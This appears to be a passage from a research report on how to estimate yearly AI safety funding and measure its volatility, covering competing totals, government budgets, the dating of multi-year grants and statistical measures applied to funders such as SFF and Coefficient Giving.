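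An earlier forecast for the same year shows how soft such totals are. A reader had put 2024 at $189 million. Of that, $50 million was for two items that the finished tally doesn't count, company safety teams and the UK government's AI taskforce. Another $25 million came from expecting FLI to give $30 million. (The reader suspected at the time that FLI would give far less.)

The largest entry in the published 2024 total of $111.2 million is now the least accurate. Replacing it with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving later announced for that year raises the whole-field total to about $216 million, an increase of 94 percent. Part of the increase comes from a broader scope, but $111.2 million is still much too low as an estimate of what the field received in 2024.

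### The 2026 dataset

A compiler on the forum LessWrong published a far more ambitious dataset in July 2026. It lists 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants worth $763.6 million that the compiler calls itemised. The compiler gave a source for each event and separated these grants from funders' annual totals, pledges and $268.5 million of venture capital in safety startups. Most estimates lack this careful separation.

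The dataset has Open Philanthropy giving $6.56 million to technical safety in 2016, which is exactly what AI Impacts estimated the entire field spent that year. The match is probably a coincidence rather than a copying mistake. The spreadsheet behind the 2024 tally lists $6,563,985 for 2016, and its values for 2015 and 2017 also match the dataset's Open Philanthropy figures, so the number seems to come from grant records. It measures Open Philanthropy's commitments, and about 85 percent of it is a single $5.6 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. AI Impacts estimated the whole field's spending and described that centre as still emerging in 2017, so its 2016 total can include very little of the grant.

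Other checks go worse for the dataset.

- The $763.6 million comes from only 79 entries, nearly $10 million each on average. Many are not grants to a recipient at all but a program's whole budget or a funder's total for the year.
- The SFF entries include all causes, and their contents change from year to year. The $42.3 million for 2023 includes Lightspeed Grants, while the $24.0 million for 2024 omits the fund's committee grants. The dataset therefore shows a fall of 43 percent, where totals built from the same components show a rise.
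- The dataset finds only $1.04 million of grants for interpretability and concludes that research attention has run about 37 times ahead of money. Open Philanthropy's grant to EleutherAI for interpretability in November 2023 was $2.6 million by itself.
- It files the UK's institute under fieldbuilding but the Canadian and Australian ones under evaluations, although all three are government bodies of the same general type. Fieldbuilding then appears as the field's largest category, at $326.1 million.

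The dataset's coverage of recent years is also thin. Its entries from January 2024 to June 2026 total about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone. The dataset is useful for finding programs and their dates, but a yearly funding series has to come from another source.

### Weiss-Blatt's map

The largest total, $2.879 billion, comes from an October 2026 map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture and a critic of the field. She traces the money behind groups that call for strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. Fortune (2025) reported her earlier finding that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research as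 evidence that the public's distrust of AI had been manufactured.

The newer total mixes grants already made with commitments she projects, so it cannot be used to calculate yearly funding. It may still serve her purpose of showing how much money supports a set of organisations. Subtracting the older total from the newer one gives up to $1.9 billion of apparent new funding in eleven months, but that difference also includes projected money and funding for any groups she added in between.

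FTX's collapse shows the risk of counting projected funding. The 2026 dataset compares the approximately $160 million that the exchange's charitable fund pledged at launch with the $18.7 million in named AI safety grants it made before the collapse. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall because the fund also gave to other causes. Still, an estimate of projected funding made in the summer of 2022 would have included money that never arrived.

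### Government budgets

Governments announce AI safety money in multi-year sums, which distort a yearly series even more than multi-year grants do because the sums are larger. The clearest case is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. In October 2025 the UK government announced £240 million for the institute. In the yearly plan behind that sum, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allotted it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that. An analyst who counted the full £240 million in 2025 would report more than three and a half times the institute's budget for that year and miss the planned 9 percent fall the year after.

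The plan describes the later money as enough to maintain current operations. Its figures are a guide, because DSIT reserves the right to move funds between years and warns that the amounts may not match final spending. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the new government was disbanding DSIT and merging its work into a larger department, which is another reason to treat the figures with caution. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a change takes twelve months and asked for assurance that the institute would keep its momentum.

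Not all of the budget fits a narrow definition of AI safety either. When the institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that its remit included chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute doesn't publish how it divides its money among these, so a compiler has to count the full amount and note that it is an upper limit. Most of the money does pay for work in the same year. The institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026).

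A second British program, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million in total and belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Under DSIT's plan, ARIA's whole budget rises 20 percent, from £184 million in 2025/26 to £220 million the next year, but the plan doesn't list programs separately, so it can't be used to estimate the change in Safeguarded AI's funding.

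What is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2026 dataset lists $10 million for it in 2024 and no later figure. The National Science Foundation (NSF) program on safe learning systems announced $10 million for each of 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that $20 million, so adding the NSF's total to Open Philanthropy's counts the $5 million twice.

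The table spreads each announced amount over the period it covers and converts currencies at the 2026 dataset's exchange rates ($1.25 to the pound). The four-year period for ARIA's program is an assumption.

| Program | Announced sum | Period | Average per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | 83 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 75 |
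| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Four years (assumed) | 18 |
| Canada's AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | 7 |
| Australia's AI safety institute | A$29.9 million | Four years | 5 |
| US center at NIST | $10 million | 2024 | 10 |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy | 2023 and 2024 | 10 |

Some of the money counted as British government funding comes from other sources. The Alignment Project, a jointly funded pool that the UK institute runs, opened in 2025 with over £15 million, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*, and has since grown to over £27 million. The 2026 dataset lists $159 million for the UK institute, which matches the dollar value of the original £100 million plus the entire pool. Its compiler noted the overlap with OpenAI and the foundation Schmidt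 Sciences but still counted their contributions as the UK's.

### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

According to the 2026 dataset, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. In the dataset's grand total, philanthropy is larger, at $415 million compared with $339 million from government. But the claim is about particular years, so it needs to be tested year by year.

Whether government or philanthropy spent more in 2023 depends on how the UK's £100 million for its taskforce is assigned to years. Counting all of it in 2023, along with $10 million from the National Science Foundation, gives $135 million of government money. Philanthropic funding on the public lists totals about $83 million, with about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $32.7 million from SFF for all causes and roughly $4.3 million from the LTFF. On this count, the government total is more than 50% higher.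 But the UK did not spend the full £100 million in the taskforce's first months. Spreading it over just two years cuts the government total to about $73 million, which is less than the philanthropic total. The Open Philanthropy figure is probably also too low, since the public list for 2024 fell well short of the funder's own total.

Coefficient Giving almost certainly committed more than governments did in both 2024 and 2025. A generous count of government money for 2024 comes to about $118 million. It includes £50 million for the UK institute, a full year of the ARIA and Canadian programs, the two US programs in the table, and $10 million for a project on defending AI against deception at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. A similarly generous count for 2025 comes to perhaps $133 million, assuming that the US center kept its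 $10 million and that a European Union item of about $10 million fell entirely in that year. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million, 2.6 times as much.

The gap should widen again in 2026, because government budgets are roughly flat while Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety. It may not pay out all of that money during the year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion across all causes, with about half going to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The other $1 billion has to cover animal welfare, science and other causes as well as AI, so the two figures probably count money at different stages, such as commitment and payment. Even $500 million for AI would be several times what the listed governments provide.

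Governments became important funders around 2023, and more of them fund the field now. Philanthropy is still the main source of grants, so a measure that treated governments as the larger part of the field would greatly understate volatility.

### Counting recipients or counting funders

Adding up recipients' budgets captures money from any source, including small donors, reserves and companies, and counts it in the year when people did the work. Regranting causes little double counting, because only the last organisation in the chain spends the money. AI Impacts, for example, listed one research centre under the Future of Humanity Institute, where the work took place, although the money had come from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI.

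Recipients are hard to find. Covering two organisations was enough for 2014, but the 2026 dataset records 24 new ones in 2024 alone, many with five staff or fewer. A compiler who misses new organisations will understate growth in the years when the field grows fastest. Independent researchers and university groups rarely publish a budget for their safety work. Recipients' announcements don't fill the gap, because they usually report commitments rather than spending. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET among the laboratory's supporters, so adding that $30 million to the funders' own totals would count most of it twice. Some of it might be counted three times, because CSET began with Open Philanthropy's money.

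Counting by funder is simpler because a few funders provide most of the money. One organisation accounts for 57 percent of the 2024 tally, or 78 percent after correcting its entry. However, this method can produce uneven annual totals. It gives a usable total for 2024 but shows funding falling by 90 percent in 2018 and then rising fifteenfold in 2019, changes that no research group would have noticed in its budget. Funder counts also omit donors who give directly and organisations living on savings.

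For a yearly series of funding, as opposed to work, adding up funders' grants is better than adding up budgets. An analyst can repeat the count every year with the same list of funders, and grants reflect the decisions that would make funding volatile. Budgets are still useful for checking whether a sharp change in grants reached the people doing research. They are also the best evidence for 2014 to 2016, when many of today's funders did not yet exist.

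### Joining series with different methods

If an analyst uses AI Impacts' estimates through 2016 and funders' grants from 2017, the series rises 559 percent in 2017, from $6.56 million to $43.2 million. AI Impacts had forecast $10.5 million for 2017, a rise of 60 percent. Most of the difference is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. A count of safety budgets would have included almost none of that grant, because OpenAI had perhaps one full-time safety researcher at the time. Without the grant, the funder figure is $13.2 million, not far from the forecast.

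This mistake is easy to miss because the two series happen to have the same value, $6.56 million, in 2016, the year where they meet. An analyst who compares them only in that year may conclude that they fit. Open Philanthropy's grants were 0.36 times AI Impacts' total in 2015, equal to it in 2016 and 4.1 times the forecast in 2017. Because the ratio varies so much, no constant factor can convert one series into the other.

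Joining estimates from different sources across several years distorts the growth rate. Growth from $40 million in 2019 to $111.2 million in 2024 averages 23 percent a year, but with the corrected 2024 total of $216 million, it averages 40 percent. The wrong end point also shifts the trend, which changes how unusual each year in between appears. Calculating yearly changes only within a single source, and leaving a gap where the method changes, avoids these errors.

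In the table, "grant tally" and "event dataset" refer to the forum tally for 2024 and the LessWrong dataset of July 2026.

| Period | Estimate, $ million | Source | Scope | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | AI Impacts | Organisations working on risk from superintelligence | Budgets, in the year of the work |
| 2015 | 3.28 | AI Impacts | Same | Same |
| 2016 | 6.56 | AI Impacts | Same | Same, with guesses for universities and companies |
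| 2017 | 10.5 | AI Impacts | Same, without some new centres | Forecast |
| 2019 | 40 | 80,000 Hours | AI risk, donors in effective altruism only | Average of 2017–2019 grants plus a guess for other donors |
| 2024 | 111.2 | Grant tally | Mainly research on advanced AI; no company teams | Funders' grants, some estimated |
| 2024 | About 216 | Grant tally, corrected | Adds Coefficient Giving's security and fieldbuilding grants | Funders' grants and one announced total |
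| 2005 to June 2026 | 763.6 | Event dataset | Research, policy, fieldbuilding and governments; all causes for SFF | 79 entries, including whole program budgets |
| Up to November 2025 | Over 1,000 | Weiss-Blatt, in Fortune | Efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI | Cumulative giving by a few donors |
| Up to October 2026, plus projections | 2,879 | Weiss-Blatt | Organisations on her map | Past grants and projected commitments |

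## Which year a grant belongs to

A five-year grant can appear in a yearly series as one large amount or as five smaller ones, and that choice can create or remove most of the measured volatility. Suppose a funder gives $20 million in one-year grants every year for five years, and in the first year also approves a $55 million five-year grant. The table shows the funder's yearly totals, in millions of dollars, under three ways of dating the large grant.

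| Dating of the $55 million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, all in the year of approval | 75 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Even spreading over five years | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Spending, if the recipient hires slowly | 25 | 28 | 32 | 34 | 36 |

Every row adds up to $155 million. In the commitment row, funding drops 73 percent in the second year. In the row that spreads grants evenly, it stays the same, and in the spending row, which uses invented figures, it grows every year. Payments could follow the commitment row if the funder pays everything up front, or the even row if it pays in equal instalments.

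Spreading a grant evenly over its term makes year-to-year changes smaller but doesn't always remove them. If the funder also gave $20 million in the years before and after these five, the evenly spread series would rise by 55 percent when the large grant began and fall by 35 percent when it ended. The commitment series would rise by 275 percent and then fall by 73 percent.

### The large grants of 2017 and 2019

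The $55 million grant in the example is modelled on Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Open Philanthropy's support for CSET was $55 million in 2019 and nothing in 2020 if the grant is dated by commitment, but $11 million in each of those years if it is spread evenly over five years.

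The original term soon stopped being a good guide because new grants overlapped with the first. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, and that August it added $38.92 million over three years to "augment" the first grant. CSET announced that its total funding would exceed $100 million from 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with the three grants' total of $101.9 million. The table assigns only these three grants to years, in millions of dollars, treating the $8 million as funding for 2021, which is an assumption.

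| Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 55.0 | 0 | 46.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread over each grant's stated term | 11.0 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Spread evenly through 2025 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

Spreading grants over their stated terms produces a 68 percent fall in 2024, but CSET may not have experienced that fall if the money lasted until 2025, as it expected. The flat series is probably wrong too, because CSET had grown to more than 50 full-time staff before its third year and so can't have spent the same amount every year.

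The other large grant of the period went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* lists the whole amount under March 2017 and mentions the yearly split only in the description, so anyone who downloads just the dates and amounts will miss it.

These terms let us recalculate Open Philanthropy's yearly totals, whose swings looked extreme in the commitment data. The second row below spreads the OpenAI and CSET grants over their terms, along with a three-year, $3.75 million grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Each grant starts in its award year, and the figures are in millions of dollars.

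| Method | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 43.2 | 4.3 | 63.8 |
| Three large grants spread evenly | 20.7 | 15.5 | 31.1 |

The 2018 fall shrinks from 90 percent to 25 percent, and the 2019 rise shrinks from nearly fifteenfold to a doubling. Even these reduced swings may be too large, because the calculation leaves other multi-year grants in their award years and omits the later years of grants from before 2017. Using months instead of whole years would make little difference. For instance, starting the OpenAI grant in March would move about $1.7 million of it into 2020.

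Spreading a grant over several years doesn't correct its classification, though. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat, so even $10 million a year probably overstates the money for safety work.

### Terms of the recent large grants

Finding a grant's length has become harder. Until mid-2025, Coefficient Giving published a summary page for most grants, and these pages often stated the length. For newer grants, an analyst has to rely mostly on announcements by Coefficient or the recipient. The table lists four large newer grants. Kairos, the only recipient not mentioned earlier, trains and supports people entering AI safety.

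| Recipient | Amount, $ million | Stated term | Average per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | None | Unknown |
| Redwood Research | Over 70 | Two years | Over 35 |
| Epoch AI | 68 | Three years | 22.7 |
| Kairos | 50 | Two years | 25 |

If all four grants belong to 2026, counting them by commitment adds about $348 million to that year. The three with known terms make up $188 million of this, or about $83 million a year when spread over their terms. If Resolution's grant were also spread, over three years, the four would add about $136 million a year, so spreading would move more than $200 million out of 2026.

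Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a $108 million base, which includes a small budget for regranting, and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Counting the full $160 million as a commitment would treat the conditional part as certain, but counting only the base would understate the grant if Resolution grows as planned. A careful series would record the base in 2026 and add the rest when Resolution meets the conditions.

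Coefficient Giving described its $68 million commitment to Epoch AI as more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch's *Funders*, a list of donations of at least $70,000, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of the commitment, so it is probably the first year's payment. Two smaller Coefficient entries bring the 2026 total to $26.1 million, about three times the $8.6 million listed for 2025. Counting the full commitment instead of the October payment would make the 2026 total more than eight times the 2025 one, and the funding would look much more volatile.

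Kairos called its $50 million from Coefficient one of the funder's largest commitments to fieldbuilding. Kairos had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six, so it will probably spend more in the second year than in the first. If so, dividing the money evenly across the years would assign too much of it to the start.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* doesn't give the length of any commitment in its total, so an analyst can't spread the money correctly across years without checking the individual grants. Amendments can also cause errors. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* reproduces the record of a three-year grant of $2.16 million from April 2024, with a note that the amount changed in July 2025. If the change was an increase, spreading the current amount from April 2024 would assign some of the added money to 2024,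 before the funder had approved it.

### The year's cut-off

Grants have become large enough for a single month to determine a year's result. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. If its 2026 total comes to exactly $1 billion, the increase over 2025 will be 185 percent. If staff had instead approved $352 million of that total in January 2027, the increase would be 85 percent, and the $352 million would count towards 2027. A delay of a few weeks can therefore change two yearly figures, even though it matters little to an organisation with money in the bank.

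July was also a busy month. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's announcement to the week of 10 July, so the August figure probably excludes that grant. Resolution received confirmation six weeks after first talking to Coefficient. When decisions come that quickly, a funder's total for a given year may depend on when applicants got in touch.

Dating grants by payment instead of approval moves some of them into the following year. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the median time from approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities abroad. A typical US nonprofit whose grant was approved in mid-December would receive its money in January, and a university abroad could wait until January for a grant approved in late October. These delays hardly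 change Coefficient's multi-year totals, because over 99.5 percent of its conditionally approved grants eventually received funding.

An analyst could test whether a result depends on when the year ends by comparing totals for overlapping twelve-month periods, such as years ending in June and years ending in December. This requires knowing the month of each grant, which grant lists often include but announced annual totals do not.

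### Spreading grants with unpublished terms

If a grant's length is unpublished, spreading it evenly across years requires a guess. Resolution's $160 million becomes $80 million a year over two years or about $53 million a year over three. The best an analyst can do is compute volatility with both a short and a long assumed length and see whether the conclusion changes. If the lengths of many of the funder's other grants are known, the typical length of similar ones is a reasonable middle assumption.

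Even a published term may not match the period when the money is spent. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that a grant normally starts when the last party signs the agreement, and that some agreements have no end date. Recipients of restricted grants can ask for more time instead of returning unspent money, and recipients of general support can usually keep it. Because recipients can often finish spending late but rarely start before the effective date, spreading a grant evenly over its term probably dates the spending too early on average.

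In its estimates of spending through 2017, AI Impacts assumed that recipients of the research grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded in 2015 spent none of the money that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and 32 percent later. It assumed this delay because money takes months to pass through university administration. AI Impacts based the percentages on combined data for the grants and warned that they would be wrong for individual grants.

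That schedule suits a group of university grants better than spreading the money evenly over three years, which would put a third of it in 2015, before much of the work had begun. But it makes the series worse when applied to the five-year grant in the opening example. If all the "later" money falls in the fourth year, the funder's totals become roughly $20 million, $40 million, $37 million, $38 million and $20 million. Funding appears to double in the second year and fall 47 percent in the fifth, although the recipient has a steady five-year grant.

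A delayed schedule therefore makes sense for university research, and an evenly spread one for established nonprofits that receive money within weeks. For a new organisation, a rising schedule based on its hiring plan would be better than either, but such plans are seldom detailed enough to give yearly amounts, so the calculation would depend on another guess.

Any kind of spreading also distorts the beginning of a series. Suppose a funder has committed $50 million every year for decades, always in five-year grants. An analyst whose records begin in 2017 would get $10 million for 2017, then $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and finally $50 million in 2021. The apparent growth comes from the missing earlier grants. The analyst should add those grants or drop the first four years from the volatility calculation.

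### The FTX Future Fund

Coefficient nearly always pays what it commits. At the FTX Future Fund, the collapsed exchange's charitable fund, commitments and payments differed widely. The figures people cite for the FTX fund also differ in scope.

| Amount, $ million | What it measures | AI safety only? |
|---|---|---|
| About 160 | Money the fund announced | No, all causes |
| About 32 | Estimated grants from February to August 2022 | Yes |
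| 18.7 | Grants traced to named recipients | Yes |

Only the $32 million and $18.7 million figures have the same scope, and the gap between them doesn't show how much money never arrived. Some of the gap may come from incomplete records, since the fund's website and grants database went offline after the collapse and survive only as copies. Some could also come from the months covered, since the analysis behind the $32 million figure includes an estimate of about $20 million for grants through June.

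The $32 million figure is an estimate of grants made, not of money that recipients kept. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August. The estimate therefore leaves out grants made after 1 August, but it may still include earlier grants that the fund never paid in full. Nobody has published a total for the AI safety money that recipients received and kept.

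Counted by year of commitment, the fund's AI safety giving falls from about $32 million in 2022 to zero in 2023. If an analyst instead treated the grants as three-year awards and spread them evenly, the series would show $10.7 million a year from 2022 through 2024. This would hide the drop and make the bankrupt fund appear to support the field in 2023 and 2024.

The same thing can happen in a recipient's series. Open Philanthropy granted Redwood Research $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023, and the FTX fund gave it $6.6 million in July 2022. Redwood's recorded commitments from the two funders therefore fell by 69 percent in 2023. If each grant, including $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, had covered two years, spreading the money evenly would reduce the fall to 15 percent. The smaller figure may be closer to the change in what Redwood could spend, but only if the FTX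 money arrived and Redwood could keep it.

A study of volatility therefore needs both series. Commitments show when funders start, stop or change their giving, and the spread series better shows how steadily recipients can work. When a funder fails, an analyst should remove any unpaid or returned money from the spread series from that date on. Otherwise, the series would smooth out the kind of sudden loss that people worry about when they call AI safety funding unstable.

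## How to compute volatility, with AI safety figures

Economists who study foreign aid, exports and employment have long measured volatility in yearly amounts. Foreign aid is probably the closest parallel to AI safety funding, because a few donors decide how much to give and the recipients have to plan around those decisions. An analyst can compute five measures from this research using yearly totals alone.

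The table applies these volatility measures to an invented series that doubles every year ($10 million, $20 million, $40 million, $80 million) and to the field's two best-known funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) figures are $33 million, $41 million, $35 million and $64 million for 2023 to 2026. The Coefficient Giving figures are $168 million, $351 million and about $1 billion for 2024 to 2026. "ln" is the natural logarithm.

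| Measure | Formula | Steady doubling | SFF | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of the yearly amounts ÷ their mean | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Standard deviation of log changes | Standard deviation of ln(this year ÷ last year) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Average absolute arc change | Mean of (this year − last year) ÷ (average of the two years), ignoring minus signs | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
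| Deviation from a fitted trend | Standard deviation of ln(actual ÷ trend) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Largest one-year fall | Largest drop ÷ the earlier year's amount | None | 15% | None |

SFF is more volatile on the second, fourth and fifth rows, and Coefficient is more volatile on the first and third. The rankings differ because the coefficient of variation and the arc change count growth as variation, and the other measures don't.

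### The five measures step by step

The coefficient of variation is the simplest measure but the least suitable for a growing field. The doubling series has a mean of 37.5 and a standard deviation of 31.0, so its coefficient of variation is 0.83. All of that comes from growth, because every log change in the series is the same (ln 2, or 0.69).

Ignoring the trend can change a study's conclusion. In *Aid Volatility*, Bulíř and Hamann (2003) compared foreign aid with tax revenue in 72 countries and found aid more volatile on average. The only study they knew of that had found the opposite was also the only one that hadn't removed the trend from its data.

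The Cuddy-Della Valle index corrects the coefficient of variation for trend. It multiplies the coefficient by the square root of one minus the adjusted R², where R² is the share of the variation that a fitted trend explains. *Cuddy-Della Valle Index for Capturing the Instability in Time Series Data*, by Shankar, Paul and colleagues, provides software for computing it. The result depends on which trend is fitted. For the doubling series, the index is 0.29 with a straight line and zero with an exponential curve.

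Using log changes avoids this choice and treats rises and falls symmetrically, so a doubling is +0.69 and a halving is −0.69. The calculation for SFF follows.

1. The log changes are ln(41 ÷ 33) = 0.22, ln(35 ÷ 41) = −0.16 and ln(64 ÷ 35) = 0.60.
2. Their mean is 0.22, equivalent to growth of about 25 percent a year.
3. The differences from the mean are about 0.00, −0.38 and 0.38, and their squares add up to 0.290.
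4. Dividing by two, one less than the number of changes, gives a variance of 0.145. Its square root is 0.38.

A standard deviation of 0.38 means that in a typical year the total ends up as much as 46 percent above or 32 percent below what average growth would have produced. Step 4 divides by two because the mean is calculated from the same three changes. Dividing by three would give 0.31, which is almost a fifth lower. The difference would be trivial in a long series.

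Log changes can't be calculated when a funder starts or stops, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. They also become very large when one year's funding is tiny. BlueDot Impact's rapid grants grew almost a thousandfold in 2026, a log change of 6.9, which would dominate any average that included it.

The arc change solves both problems. *Gross Job Creation and Destruction* (Davis and Haltiwanger, 1990) used it to study employment at American factories, many of which opened or closed during the period. It runs from −2 for a closure to +2 for an opening, and is close to the log change when the change is small. BlueDot's arc change is just under 2, and the FTX Future Fund's drop to nothing in 2023 is −2. SFF's three arc changes are 8 ÷ 37 = 0.22, −6 ÷ 38 = −0.16 and 29 ÷ 49.5 = 0.59, with an average size of 0.32.

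This average has two weaknesses. It doesn't subtract growth, so steady doubling scores 0.67, and it counts a closure as −2 whether the funder gave $1 million or $100 million. In *Variability*, Heath describes an alternative from ecology as more robust than the coefficient of variation and less distorted by rare events. It also allows zeros, but it compares every year with every other year, so it too counts steady growth as variation.

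To measure deviations from a trend, Bulíř and Hamann fitted a smooth curve to each country's series with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method, and took the variance of the deviations from that curve. The analyst has to choose how smooth the curve should be. *Measuring macroeconomic volatility* (Cariolle 2012) found that export revenue in 134 countries had an average volatility of 9.2 percent with a flexible curve and 13.3 percent with a stiff one. The stiff curve raised the average by almost half, but countries mostly kept their relative positions (the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87).

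The filter is also least reliable at the beginning and end of a series, which make up most of a four-year series. Four points can support little more than a line with constant yearly growth. For SFF, that line grows by 20 percent a year, from $31.7 million in 2023 to $54.9 million in 2026. SFF's giving was 23 percent below the line in 2025 and 17 percent above it in 2026. The standard deviation around the line is 0.23 when the sum of squared deviations is divided by two, the number of years minus the two quantities that define the line. Cariolle's formula divides by four instead and would give about 0.15.

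Even this simple trend shifts when a new year of data is added. A line fitted to 2023 through 2025 puts 2025 funding 6 percent below trend. With 2026 included, the same 2025 figure is 23 percent below.

The largest one-year fall matters because a standard deviation treats rises and falls alike, though their consequences differ. A nonprofit can save some of the extra money if it receives 40 percent more than expected, but it may have to lay off staff if it receives 40 percent less. *Measuring the Cost of Aid Volatility*, a Brookings Institution working paper, estimated that volatility wastes 15 to 20 percent of the value of foreign aid, and attributed the high cost to rare, very large falls. The loss ranged from 7 to 28 cents per dollar, depending on the donor.

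A longer series has more chances to contain a bad year, so the largest fall tends to grow with the number of years. If SFF's log changes follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation computed above, the chance of at least one fall of more than 30 percent is 18 percent over three changes and 74 percent over twenty. Comparisons of the largest fall are fair only between series that have the same length and use the same rule for dating multi-year grants.

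### The faster-growing funder with the lower score

The log changes in Coefficient Giving's commitments are 0.74 and 1.05. Both are larger than any of SFF's, but they are close to each other, so their standard deviation is 0.22, compared with 0.38 for SFF.

There is a good case for accepting this result because volatility means variation around a trend, and Coefficient's growth was fairly even. An organisation whose funding rises every year never has to cut its budget. SFF's total, by contrast, fell in 2025 and then rose by more than 80 percent. Readers interested in growth can look at the growth rate separately.

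The case against measuring volatility around a trend is that nobody knew the trend in advance. The trend of 144 percent a year can only be fitted once all three totals are known, and in March 2026 Coefficient wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically. Cariolle distinguishes variability, which includes every temporary movement, from uncertainty, which includes only the movements people couldn't predict. Recipients could hardly have planned for Coefficient's growth, even though it was smooth in hindsight.

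The measure also counts levelling off at a high level as volatility. If Coefficient commits exactly $1 billion again in 2027, its third log change will be zero, and the standard deviation will rise from 0.22 to 0.54 even though its giving will be flat that year.

The low score therefore describes fairly well how even the growth was, but it is a poor guide to how predictable the money was. It is also sensitive to the amount and timing of funding in 2026. The standard deviation is 0.35 if the 2026 total comes to $1.2 billion, and it would be 0.09 if the commitments from August 2026 had slipped into the following January.

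### How little three or four years can show

SFF's 0.38 is estimated from three changes, and another three years of the same underlying behaviour could easily give a very different number. If the log changes are independent and normally distributed, the sum of their squared differences from the mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution. With three changes, 95 percent of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. Dividing SFF's sum of 0.290 by each limit and taking the square root gives a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation of 0.20 to 2.4.

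At the bottom of that range, SFF's giving would typically stay within about 20 percent of steady growth. At the top, giving in a typical year could be eleven times the expected total, or one eleventh of it. Few people would believe the upper end, but they would be relying on general knowledge of the fund, because the three changes alone can't rule it out. The interval for Coefficient, which has only two changes, is even wider, from 0.10 to 7.0.

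The next table gives the limits for other lengths. Multiplying a measured standard deviation by the two factors gives the interval.

| Yearly changes | Lower factor | Upper factor | Interval for a measured 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 | 0.17 to 12.1 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 | 0.20 to 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 0.23 to 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 0.26 to 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 0.29 to 0.56 |

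These intervals are too wide to show which funder is more volatile. SFF's variance is three times Coefficient's, but if both funders were equally volatile, chance would produce a ratio at least that high 38 percent of the time. With so few changes, the ratio would have to be about 200 to conclude at the usual 5 percent level that SFF is more volatile.

Going further back helps with SFF, whose round totals from 2019 to 2026 provide seven changes, with a standard deviation of 0.53 and an interval of 0.34 to 1.17. But the fund was just starting in the early years, and its 2019 total covers a single round in the last quarter, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Starting in 2021 leaves five changes and lowers the standard deviation by a third, to 0.35, with an interval of 0.21 to 1.02. That is probably the best available estimate for the fund as it operates now, though dropping the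 early years is a judgement.

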